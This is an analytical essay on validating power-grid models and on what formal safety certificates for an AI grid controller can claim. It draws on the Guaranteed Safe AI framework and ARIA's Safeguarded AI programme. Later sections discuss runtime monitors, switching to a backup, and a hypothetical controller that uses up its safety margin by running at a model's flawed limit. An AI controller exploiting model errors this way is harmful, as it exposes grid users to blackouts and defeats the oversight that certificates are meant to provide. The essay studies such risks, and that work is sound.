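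Engineers can check whether a phasor model's simplifications matter for a given fault by comparing it with an EMT model of the same equipment. Quint and colleagues give two examples involving direct-current links. In one, the phasor model was stable and the EMT model unstable, and in the other it was the reverse. A planner therefore can't assume that phasor models always overstate stability or always understate it. Agreement between the two models is limited evidence that they are right, because somebody may have built both from the same settings file and left the same relay out of both.

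### Deliberate small disturbances

Engineers can also gently disturb the grid to check their models. Bonneville's engineers, for example, switch on a braking resistor for about half a second. Yang and Kosterev used recordings from one such event in August 2008 to check models of gas and hydroelectric plants. Because engineers know the size of the disturbance and can repeat it, a change in a plant's response is a good reason to look for a change at the plant.

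The choice of disturbance matters. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, argue that the purpose of a model should determine the experiment used to validate it. In terms of the variance formula, an engineer who wants to predict z should choose a test that makes

cᵀ F⁻¹ c

as small as possible while voltage and frequency stay within safe limits. That test may determine some parameters badly, which is acceptable if z doesn't depend on them.

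Small disturbances cannot reveal behaviour that only a large one triggers. A test that moves frequency by 20 millihertz gets no response from a governor with a deadband of 36 millihertz, however many times the engineer repeats it. Small disturbances also don't reveal the limit on governor output in the frequency example. The engineer could instead ask the power stations to raise their output as far as they can, but this would show only what they can deliver eventually, while the response to a sudden loss depends on what they can deliver within seconds.

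### The frequency example with ranges

Suppose the engineer in that example has run no such test. The recorded loss of 0.03 fixes G + D at 21, and general knowledge of loads puts D between 1 and 3. The limit on governor output is supposed to be 0.07, but it might be as low as 0.05 if some stations are already running near full power. After a loss of 0.08, the settled frequency could be any of these:

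| Governor limit | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 49.50 Hz | 49.75 Hz | 49.81 Hz |
| 0.06 | 49.00 Hz | 49.50 Hz | 49.67 Hz |
| 0.05 | 48.50 Hz | 49.25 Hz | 49.50 Hz |

The worst case is 49.50 hertz if the limit is 0.07, but 48.50 hertz if it may be 0.05. All nine models reproduce the earlier event exactly, because the governors supplied less than 0.03 during it. A least-squares search would have returned only one of these models.

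### Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

A Bayesian calibration keeps all nine and gives each a probability. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | recording) ∝ p(recording | θ) · p(θ)

where p(θ) is the engineer's belief about the parameters before seeing the recording. Here p(recording | θ) is the same for every model in the table, so the recording doesn't change their relative probabilities.

If the governor limit is known to be 0.07 and every value of D from 1 to 3 is equally probable, the chance that frequency settles below 49.6 hertz is 12.5 per cent. If the engineer instead thinks D is three times as likely to lie above 2 as below it, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, although the data have not changed. An operator who relies on either figure needs to know that it depends on the engineer's prior belief.

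Models with many parameters rarely allow such a direct calculation, so engineers use an ensemble, a collection of perhaps a hundred parameter sets that all fit the recordings reasonably well. They simulate the new disturbance with each set and look at the spread of the results. In the 2016 exercise, the Pacific Northwest team used an ensemble Kalman filter, which adjusts the parameter sets as each measurement arrives. For prediction, the spread among the sets matters as much as their average.

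An ensemble of models is useful only if it is wide enough. Calculated ranges can be far too narrow, as they were in the 39-bus test by Albustami and colleagues. Adding more models doesn't help if they all omit the same relay.

### Set membership and model invalidation

Set-membership estimation avoids probabilities. The engineer states the largest error ε that measurement and modelling could plausibly cause, and keeps every parameter set for which

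|M(t, θ) − y(t)| ≤ ε at every recorded instant

where M is the simulated output and y the recorded one. In the frequency example, suppose the recorded drop was 0.0714 hertz, give or take 0.002. Any G and D whose sum lies between 20.4 and 21.6 are then acceptable, with any governor limit above 0.029. Measuring frequency more accurately would narrow the range for the sum but would hardly affect the range for the limit.

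The weak point is the choice of the bound ε. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, note that a bound that is too wide leaves too many models, while one that is too narrow may leave none. If none remain, either the bound or the model's structure must be wrong.

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, turned this idea into a formal test, now usually called model invalidation. They considered models in which some of the dynamics are themselves uncertain. In simplified notation, such a model is

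y = F(Δ)[w, u], with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1

where u is the known input, w the unknown noise and disturbances, and Δ the unknown part of the dynamics. The test looks for the smallest w and Δ that together reproduce the recording exactly. If no pair within the limits can do so, the recording invalidates the model.

Placing the uncertainty inside the dynamics matters because feedback can magnify it. In the earlier example of a plant and grid that affect each other, v was d/(1 − ZG) and ZG was 0.9, so a 5 per cent error in G nearly doubled v. If G is uncertain by a little over 11 per cent, ZG can reach 1, and the set of possible models includes an unstable grid. A model with noise added only to its output could not predict that instability.

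Smith and Doyle wrote that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it." A later experiment may still contradict a model that has passed their test. They also pointed out that engineers can often attribute the same mismatch entirely to noise or entirely to uncertain dynamics, and may need many experiments to separate the two. Their version of the test applies to linear models and measurements expressed by frequency, so it suits small oscillations better than a plant that suddenly trips. Poolla was already working on a version for data sampled in time.

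### Reachset conformance, step by step

Both of these methods require the engineer to decide in advance how large the uncertainty is. A newer method calculates the smallest uncertainty that covers the recordings. It is based on a property called reachset conformance. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), Althoff and Dolan introduced this property in 2012, and Roehm and colleagues formalised it in 2016.

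A model's reachable set at a given moment contains every output the model could produce at that moment, given its uncertainties. The model is reachset-conformant if this set always contains every output the real system could produce. In that case, if the model cannot reach a dangerous voltage, the real system cannot either.

The algorithm in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) works as follows, slightly simplified:

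1. Choose an ordinary model and list the quantities that may differ from their expected values, such as the starting condition, outside disturbances and measurement errors. Quantity j may differ by up to αⱼ, which the algorithm has to find.
2. Simulate each recorded event with the ordinary model and subtract the result from the recording. Call the difference d.
3. Linearise the model around each simulation. This gives a matrix M of how much a small change in each quantity moves the output at each instant.
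4. Calculate a cost γⱼ for each quantity, equal to how much a unit increase in αⱼ widens the predicted ranges in a set of representative simulations.
5. Find the αⱼ that minimise Σ γⱼαⱼ, on condition that every recording has some deviations β with d = Mβ and |βⱼ| ≤ αⱼ.
6. Add an allowance for the error caused by linearising.

Step 5 is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Reachset conformance allows β to differ at each instant, so the model must be able to reach every recorded point but need not reproduce the whole curve. A stricter version, trace conformance, requires a single β for the entire recording.

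The method comes with a guarantee for new events. With n recordings and q uncertain quantities, the model will on average cover at least

1 − q/(n + 1)

of new events. For five quantities and 30 disturbances, that is 84 per cent. For one quantity and five disturbances it is 83 per cent, the same as conformal prediction gave. Lützow and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than the model assumed. In 2,400 repetitions, coverage fell below a bound with 99 per cent confidence only five times, when up to 24 would have been acceptable.

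Their other examples are a small drone and an industrial robot, for which data are far easier to collect than for a grid. With the pendulum, it took 500 recordings to be nearly certain of at least 95 per cent coverage. At 10 to 15 disturbances a year, recording as many on the western grid would take 33 to 50 years. The guarantee also requires past and future events to come from the same distribution. If engineers design the test events, the guarantee covers only further events designed in the same way, not those that occur in operation.

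### A conformant set can miss most of the possible models

The frequency example shows how much depends on step 1. Suppose the engineer starts from model A and lists only one uncertain quantity, the size of the lost generation. In the ordinary trips on record, the model's settled frequency is wrong by up to 4 millihertz. An error of 0.0017 in the size of the loss is enough to account for that, so the algorithm returns 0.0017.

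The resulting model covers every recording. After a loss of 0.08, it predicts a settled frequency between 49.42 and 49.58 hertz, whereas the predictions of the nine models in the table range from 48.50 to 49.81 hertz. Most of those predictions fall outside the resulting model's range, although the nine models fit the recorded loss of 0.03 just as well.

Adding the governor limit to the list would not solve the problem. No recording comes near the limit, so varying it would not help to cover any of them. Since the algorithm minimises the total uncertainty, it would normally give the limit a range of zero. Minimising the uncertainty is sensible for measurement noise, because the absence of any sign of a large error is some evidence that the error is small. But no event has tested the governor limit, so the engineer has to set its range by hand, using a plant test or the manufacturer's data.

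Plants that switch between control modes pose a similar problem. Bonneville Power Administration (2016) reported that a model very rarely matches all of a plant's events, because the operating mode can differ between events. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes how to handle this in robots by sorting the data by mode and fitting a separate uncertainty set to each. If a plant was never recorded in a particular mode, there are no data to fit for that mode.

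The method is better suited to equipment that changes. In their brake-system study, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend widening the set immediately after a modification and narrowing it again as new measurements arrive. A planner could do the same after a firmware update, but someone would have to know enough about the update to decide how much to widen the set.

The same study proves that conformant models of separate parts, when connected, form a conformant model of the whole, even with feedback. If 20 plants could each have one of three software versions, engineers could analyse 60 plant models instead of about 3.5 billion combinations. But the statistical guarantee weakens as parts are added. If each of 100 plant models has a 99 per cent probability of covering a new event, independently of the others, the probability that all 100 cover it is only 37 per cent.

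### What a wide set costs

Suppose the operator in the frequency example wants frequency to settle no lower than 49.5 hertz after the largest single loss. With governor limit L, the loss can then be at most L + 0.01D. On a 30-gigawatt grid this gives

| Models the operator protects against | Largest permitted loss |
|---|---|
| Model B only | 3,000 MW |
| Model A only | 2,400 MW |
| All nine in the table | 1,800 MW |

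Protecting against all nine means running large plants and import lines at lower output, or paying for more reserve. Engineers can also use the set of models to calculate how much better evidence would help, and so decide what to measure next. For example, a test proving that the governors can deliver 0.07 within seconds would raise the permitted loss from 1,800 to 2,400 megawatts, even if D remained just as uncertain.

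Some sets are too wide to use. In *Impacts of Minimum Technical Requirements and IBR Control Strategies*, Lyu, Hoke and colleagues simulated one severe fault on a simplified western grid with about 150 gigawatts of generation. They varied the inverters' spare capacity, their trip settings, and whether they were grid-following (measuring the grid's voltage and adjusting their current to it) or grid-forming (setting a voltage of their own). The table shows how much generation tripped.

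| Inverter control | Trip settings from 2003 standard | Trip settings from 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-following, no reserve | 93.2 GW | 146.2 GW |
| Grid-following, 10% reserve | 9.0 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Grid-forming, no reserve | 4.4 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Grid-forming, 10% reserve | 3.0 GW | 0.5 GW |

A planner who knew none of these settings would have to allow for anything from a minor loss to the collapse of nearly the whole grid. Knowing that the inverters were grid-forming would narrow the range to 0.5–4.4 gigawatts. These results come from simulations of an unusually long fault, but they suggest that an accurate inventory of equipment can narrow the range of predicted outcomes far more than another round of calibration.

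Sometimes no single action is safe for every model in a set. The Spanish operators connected lines to damp oscillations, but doing so also raised the voltage. If the grid breaks apart without those lines in one model and suffers overvoltage with them in another, the operator has to rule out one of the models or find a different remedy.

Engineers could respond by discarding the least plausible models, and to some extent they must, but a narrow set may not include a model that matches the real grid. Suppose the operator has limited the largest loss to 1,800 megawatts, but the real governor limit is 0.04 because more stations than expected are in a mode that doesn't respond. With D at 1, frequency settles at 49.0 hertz instead of 49.5. The same happens if the limit is 0.05 as assumed but small generators supplying 300 megawatts disconnect below 49.6 hertz, a mechanism that none of the nine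 models contains. Both versions of the grid would have produced exactly the same recording after the loss of 0.03.

Allowing for a governor limit of 0.04 would have protected an operator in both cases, though only by luck in the second. This is a good reason to add a margin beyond the uncertainties engineers can identify. Here the margin would have reduced the permitted loss to 1,500 megawatts, but the recordings could not have shown whether that was enough.

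## What a safety certificate for a grid controller can claim

Suppose an AI controller now decides how large a single loss the grid can risk, as the operator did in the frequency example. Every few minutes it sets the output of each power station and the flow on a large import line. Imported power is cheap, so the controller imports as much as its rules allow, and a failure of the import line would be the grid's largest single loss. The controller comes with a certificate, which is a checkable proof or probability bound showing that it meets its safety specification in a mathematical model of the grid.

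### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of methods for producing such certificates. Each has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

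For the import controller, the world model might be model B from the frequency example, and the specification might be that frequency must not settle below 49.5 hertz if the import line trips. As before, the largest loss that meets this limit is L + 0.01D, where L is the governor limit and D the load response. In model B this is 3,000 megawatts, so the proof only requires the verifier to check that the controller never sets a higher flow on the line.

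A typical certificate in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the plan for a British research programme, guarantees that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of outcome B at time t₁ lies within a stated range. Ammann, in the *Safeguarded AI* thesis that replaced this plan in May 2026, warns that it may be impractical to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Ammann instead proposes training an AI to find a mathematical object that is hard to discover but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that decreases along every path the system can take, so the system has to settle. A small, trusted program then checks the object, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.

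The framework also requires the world model to include every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, meaning that it allows more behaviour than the real system can show. Model B doesn't meet this requirement because it leaves out small generators that disconnect at low frequency and data centres that leave the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore reject the import controller's certificate, even though the proof is correct. The same requirement would have ruled out most of the models that failed to predict real disturbances, but only if someone had known what was missing from them.

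### How the framework would check its world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the bottom is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and above those are models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, so a grid model might use well-established physics for its lines and audited documents for its relay settings.

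In most of the proposed checks, experts would audit the model or computers would derive parts of it from physics, instead of anyone comparing it with events. For models that an AI writes, Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges but don't prescribe a test for it. They warn that machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, and say Bayesian inference solves this in theory by keeping a distribution of models. In the frequency example, however, the probabilities of the nine models would still come from the engineer's prior belief.

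They also concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety depends on facts that physics doesn't determine, such as whether a molecule is toxic to humans. On a grid, such facts include transformer ratios and the voltages at which relays trip.

The paper argues against relying on tests alone. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them. The same objection applies to a world model that engineers accept because it reproduced past disturbances, so the framework moves the problem from the AI to the model. This is still an improvement, because engineers can inspect a grid model one equation at a time, which they can't do with a large neural network.

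Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n time steps, a controller that is proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A very small ε can be misleading on a grid. Suppose there are 12 disturbances a year and the model mispredicts one in ten of them. With 15-minute steps, a year has 35,040 steps, and the model is wrong in only about three of every 100,000. Yet its chance of getting through a year without a misprediction is about 30 per cent. The quiet steps make the model look reliable but provide hardly any evidence about disturbances, and far too few disturbances have been recorded to show that ε is tiny.

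### ARIA's programme and SAGEflex

Dalrymple's 2024 plan described a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It listed balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Suitable problems had to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Their difficulty should come from many interacting parts rather than from gaps in scientific understanding or trouble measuring the system.

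By these criteria, some grid problems are much more suitable than others. Matching supply and demand over the next few hours involves many components, but engineers understand them and meters record the results. The grid's response to a severe disturbance is less suitable because it depends on settings that planners often can't see. After the Spanish blackout, for example, the owner of one transformer could not say what its ratio had been.

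In November 2025 ARIA changed direction and cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive anyway. His new leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids from attack. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems controlled by software, made cybersecurity the main application, and let existing projects run to completion. Under Ammann's thesis, the £18 million goes to tools for modelling and verification, and grid balancing remains an example of what those tools might later make possible. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace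 of AI, so the change is not evidence that certifying a grid controller proved impossible.

One of those existing projects, SAGEflex, was about grids. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, and studied how to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries by giving each its own learned controller. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, said in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* that the absence of rigorous safeguards was the fundamental gap holding back industry. The team planned to develop test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to ARIA's method of certification.

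PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists two main outputs and describes neither as formally verified. One showed that AI data centres could help steady grid frequency by quickly limiting the power their processors use. The other is a training method that Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe in *GradMAP*. They simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network with 123 buses. Each home had a small neural network that used only local information to control a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Training used 12 months of data and took 15 minutes on one workstation. When tested on the following January, the controllers cost about 12 per cent less to run than a simple fixed strategy.

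These tests on held-out data do not prove that the controllers are safe. On one test day the voltage reached 1.0595 times normal, above the limit of 1.05, so a verifier would have rejected a claim that the controllers always keep the voltage within the limit, even in their own model. That model calculates a steady state every 15 minutes and contains no dynamics or protective relays, so a certificate based on it could not cover a cascade that lasts seconds. The first stage of ARIA's funding was mainly for gathering requirements and drafting models, so the absence of a certificate does not mean that SAGEflex failed.

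*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) derives probability bounds for a learned controller of soft open points, power-electronic devices that steer power between parts of a local network. A physics-based step adjusts the controller's proposed actions to respect the devices' limits. But such a guarantee needs correct inputs. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) points out that the safety layer in an earlier method requires the network's parameters to be known in advance. Current learned controllers also struggled with realistic conditions, including hard physical limits, in *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which several AI controllers run a simulated grid together.

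### The argument against relying on the certificate

The reasons for doubt fit into a short argument:

1. The proof holds relative to the model.
2. Engineers accept the model because it reproduces past disturbances.
3. Those disturbances leave some behaviour that matters for safety undetermined.
4. The grid will meet conditions outside the record.

Therefore the certificate does not cover the real grid in those conditions.

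The conclusion is that nobody has shown the controller to be safe there, not that it is dangerous. The first premise is true by definition, since Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as relative to a world model. The proof for the import controller contains no mistake, but it may not hold on the real grid. Suppose the real grid behaves like model A, in which D is 1. Models A and B reproduce a recorded 900-megawatt trip equally well. If the line fails while carrying 3,000 megawatts, model B predicts that frequency will settle at 49.5 hertz, but on the real grid it would settle at 48.5 if nothing else disconnected.

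A defender of the certificate can challenge each of the other three premises.

### Evidence other than past disturbances

Engineers can use known physics, plant and laboratory tests, and the manufacturers' code, as well as past disturbances, to decide whether to accept a model. For the import controller, no recorded trip has provided direct evidence for L, but a test of how much power the governors can deliver within seconds would.

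So the second premise describes a common weakness, but not one that every model has. An engineer who has checked the relevant settings at each plant has a much stronger case than one who has only matched curves. But a laboratory test covers only the software version tested, and an audit depends on the quality of the records it uses.

AI could help with the records. Dalrymple's plan includes AI systems that extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, and suggest corrections where the data are inconsistent. It also lists updating network models, for example with new rooftop solar panels, as a possible application. People are slow at comparing thousands of settings files, so AI could remove many ordinary errors. It would not detect a setting that is wrong in every file, and somebody would still have to compare the files with the equipment.

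### Allowing for behaviour the record leaves open

If the recordings can't determine some behaviour, the world model can include every plausible version of it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict exactly. The model specifies a set of things people might do, and the verifier has to prove the controller safe for all of them. Engineers could treat relay settings the same way and require the proof to hold for every trip threshold consistent with the recordings.

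For the import controller, covering all nine models from the frequency example lowers the certified flow from 3,000 megawatts to 1,800, the limit calculated earlier. Covering all the models is the best answer to the argument, and the framework's term for this is over-approximation. For every uncertainty that engineers have listed and bounded correctly, the third premise no longer supports the argument.

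A safety certificate doesn't cover effects that the modelers left out, such as small generators disconnecting as frequency falls. A reviewer can check whether the proof covers every effect they included, but no calculation within the model can show that they included every relevant one.

### Limiting the conditions the certificate covers

Engineers can also avoid the fourth premise by certifying the controller only for conditions they have evidence about. In Dalrymple's form of certificate, these conditions are the "if" part, A. The import controller's certificate might apply only while a certain number of generators are running with working governors, and only to the loss of one line. When these conditions no longer hold, the operator uses something else in place of the controller.

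This works well for conditions that operators can choose. On the day of the Spanish blackout, a certificate that required more voltage-controlling generators would have forced the operator to decide openly, in advance, whether to schedule them or run the grid without the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. On a grid, each morning's certificate could use that day's list of generators, lines and reactors.

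A certificate restricted to certain conditions can be true, but it covers fewer situations, and the severe ones are the most likely to be excluded. Operators cannot control the weather or whether a second failure follows the first. In Great Britain in 2019, a single lightning strike set off several losses of generation within seconds. A certificate covering only one loss would have been correct, but it would have stopped applying almost immediately. Operators also cannot always tell whether the certificate's conditions hold. If a manufacturer has changed an inverter's software without telling the operator, every measurement may be within the certified range even though the certificate no longer describes the plant.

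### How the controller changes the grid

A controller helps create the grid's conditions, which the argument so far has treated as external. Dalrymple and colleagues note that using powerful AI is likely to produce new situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

The GradMAP experiment measures one such change. Zhou and colleagues trained the 1,000 controllers twice, once with prices alone and once with an added penalty for breaking voltage limits. The table shows the voltage range on each of the network's three phases during one test day, as multiples of normal voltage. The permitted range was 0.95 to 1.05.

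| Phase | Trained on prices alone | Trained with voltage limits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.968–1.081 | 0.970–1.058 |
| Second | 1.000–1.049 | 0.995–1.055 |
| Third | 0.988–1.086 | 0.987–1.060 |

With prices alone, the controllers all responded to the afternoon peak by cutting demand or raising generation, and the voltage on two phases rose well above the limit, although each controller's action was harmless on its own. A recording of the network from before such controllers existed would be weak evidence about this risk, because it would contain no afternoon on which 1,000 homes reacted to the same price. Training with voltage limits cut the largest violation from 0.036 to 0.0095 and raised the day's cost by about 6 per cent. It also pushed the second phase, which had been within the limit, slightly above it.

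A controller can also make a model's errors matter more. Past trips in the frequency example were around 900 megawatts, where models A and B agree. A controller that minimises cost in model B raises the import to 3,000 megawatts, where the models differ by one hertz. It does this without needing to detect the error, because the power is cheap and the limit is too high. An import of 2,400 megawatts would leave the proof a margin of 600 megawatts, just enough to absorb the error if the real grid behaves like model A, but the controller uses up that margin by running at the limit.

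Choosing between many plans has a similar effect. Suppose a controller compares 100 plans that are equally safe in reality, and the model's errors in their voltage margins are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 kilovolts. The plan that looks safest will look about 5 kilovolts safer than it is, on average, because the controller has selected the plan whose margin the model overestimates most. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find no bias.

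GradMAP can't show how large this effect is on a real network, because Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the controllers in the same network model. They reduced one possible source of error by using battery efficiencies fitted to measurements instead of the usual constant. Measuring the effect directly would require training a controller in one model, running it in another with different settings and protections, and comparing its safety margins in the two. A validation record for a certified controller should also include disturbances that occurred while the controller was running the grid, because the grid was operated differently before then.

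### Monitoring the model and switching to a backup

In addition to a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and disabling the AI if observations suggest that the world model is wrong. They add that a trustworthy backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, for example. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system.

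A grid can't stop either. Its backup might be a fixed rule that raises a battery's output in proportion to the fall in frequency, with imports held at a cautious level. The backup only helps if

detection time + switching time + response time < time until damage

If the import line trips at 3,000 megawatts on a grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, frequency starts to fall at 0.625 hertz per second. At that rate it reaches 49.5 hertz in 0.8 seconds. Ordinary control-room telemetry is too slow for this, but a PMU takes at least 24 samples in that time, and some equipment can respond fast enough. Operators buy frequency response that must arrive in less than a second, according to Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* page. Researchers are also developing learned controllers for this period. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in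 Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes one to damp generator swings quickly after a fault and so prevent cascading failures.

An automatic backup sometimes has enough time to act. In Spain, 19 seconds passed between the first large trip and the second, which is plenty of time for a backup, though Spain lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only three seconds later. However, a backup also needs equipment that can correct the problem. On a grid with few generators controlling voltage and reactors that operators switch by hand, changing the software in 50 milliseconds would not have provided more reactive power. For much faster events, such as an inverter that trips after 0.2 milliseconds of overcurrent, no central monitor can act before the plant disconnects, so it can only limit what follows.

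The monitor also has to detect the error. If the model omits a protection setting, such as the South Australian wind farms' limit on repeated voltage dips, the omission causes no mismatch with measurements until that protection operates. For the import controller, a monitor that checked settled frequency after every ordinary trip would show perfect agreement with model B until the line failed, when it would be too late to reverse the decision to import 3,000 megawatts.

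A better monitor would track quantities that plausible models predict differently, such as governor output, which differs between models A and B even after an ordinary trip. This would reveal the wrong load response in time to lower the import limit, but it would not reveal the limit on governor output.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. A check that runs once a second and gives a false alarm one time in a million will produce about 32 false alarms a year. If thousands of batteries then switch to their backup setting together, the change in power may itself be a large disturbance, as it was when Virginia's data centres moved to backup power. Engineers would therefore have to certify the switch too. The backup should also depend on fewer assumptions than the main controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for autonomous vehicles. A backup designed with the same wrong relay settings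 would probably fail at the same moment.

### Is an accurate enough model possible?

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple acknowledges in his plan that many people consider quantitative guarantees impossible or impractical. Oreskes and colleagues raised a similar objection to verifying models of natural systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where the model is less reliable. For a grid, this works for uncertainties that engineers have identified, as it did when the certified import fell to 1,800 megawatts, but a mechanism they don't know about leaves the guarantee as strong as before.

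Their second reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This may be true of such an AI, but it has little bearing on a grid controller, which can cause a blackout by accident without predicting anything correctly. And even if an accurate model of a grid is possible, the planner may not have one.

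The third reply is the most persuasive. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers and regulators can dispute a particular relay setting or reserve level. Ammann makes a similar point about the remaining work, writing that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". But approaches differ in how much they assume. Limiting the import to 1,500 megawatts is safe under a wider range of assumptions than limiting it to 3,000, whether or not anyone has written a proof.

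### Comparison with today's operators

Grid operators have relied on well-established physics and mathematical models for decades, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Texas used such models to set most of its stability limits, even though the models had gaps. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI controller only because its certificate relies on a model while accepting human decisions that rely on the same one.

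Engineers now simulate a selection of cases, whereas a proof can cover every state in a defined range. It can rule out a programming error, or a dangerous action in a situation nobody thought to simulate. Verifying Spain's damping procedure against a model that included both oscillations and voltage might have exposed the danger beforehand.

The comparison is less favourable if the controller changes how the grid operates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a grid has a 2 per cent chance each year of a blackout from operating mistakes and a 1 per cent chance of one from behaviour missing from the model. A certified controller that eliminates the mistakes reduces the total risk from about 3 per cent to 1 per cent. But if it also runs the grid closer to the model's limits and so raises the second risk to 4 per cent, a blackout becomes more likely than before. A fair comparison should therefore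 hold the safety margins equal. There is a good case for a certified controller that keeps today's margins, but one that saves money by reducing them needs better evidence about the model than operators have needed until now.

### What the certificate should state

A sound certificate would include the assumptions and the evidence for them along with the proof. For the import controller, it might look like this:

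| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the import line trips, frequency settles at 49.5 hertz or higher |
| Permitted action | Import no more than 1,800 megawatts |
| Validity domain | Listed generators running with governors on; all lines in service; no other loss before frequency recovers |
| Assumed bounds | Governor limit at least 0.05; load response at least 1; no generation or load disconnects by itself above 49.5 hertz |
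| Evidence for the bounds | Dated plant tests for the governors; general knowledge of loads; owners' records for disconnection settings |
| Untested behaviour | Governor output above 0.029; any equipment's response to a settled frequency below 49.93 hertz |
| Monitoring | Compare governor output with the model after every trip; cut imports if they disagree or if reserve falls |
| Changes that void it | New firmware or settings at a listed plant; a new large load; any change to the controller |

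The entry for untested behaviour is the only one that a proof alone would never produce. The largest recorded loss was 900 megawatts, so the certificate's guarantees for a loss of 1,800 megawatts depend entirely on the assumed bounds. An operator who reads this entry can decide whether to pay for another test or run with a larger margin. The assumption about disconnections also needs particular attention because it is based on records of a kind that have often been wrong.

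Someone has to enforce the final entry. Under the Texas rule on reporting new settings, an invalid certificate could appear valid for up to 30 days. A stricter rule would suspend the certificate as soon as an owner changes anything on the list, and restore it only after the verifier checks the revised model. Ammann notes that people who did not produce a proof need a reason to believe it refers to the system in front of them. For a grid, the certificate would therefore have to identify the exact software and settings at each plant, and the operator would need a way to confirm the equipment is still running them.
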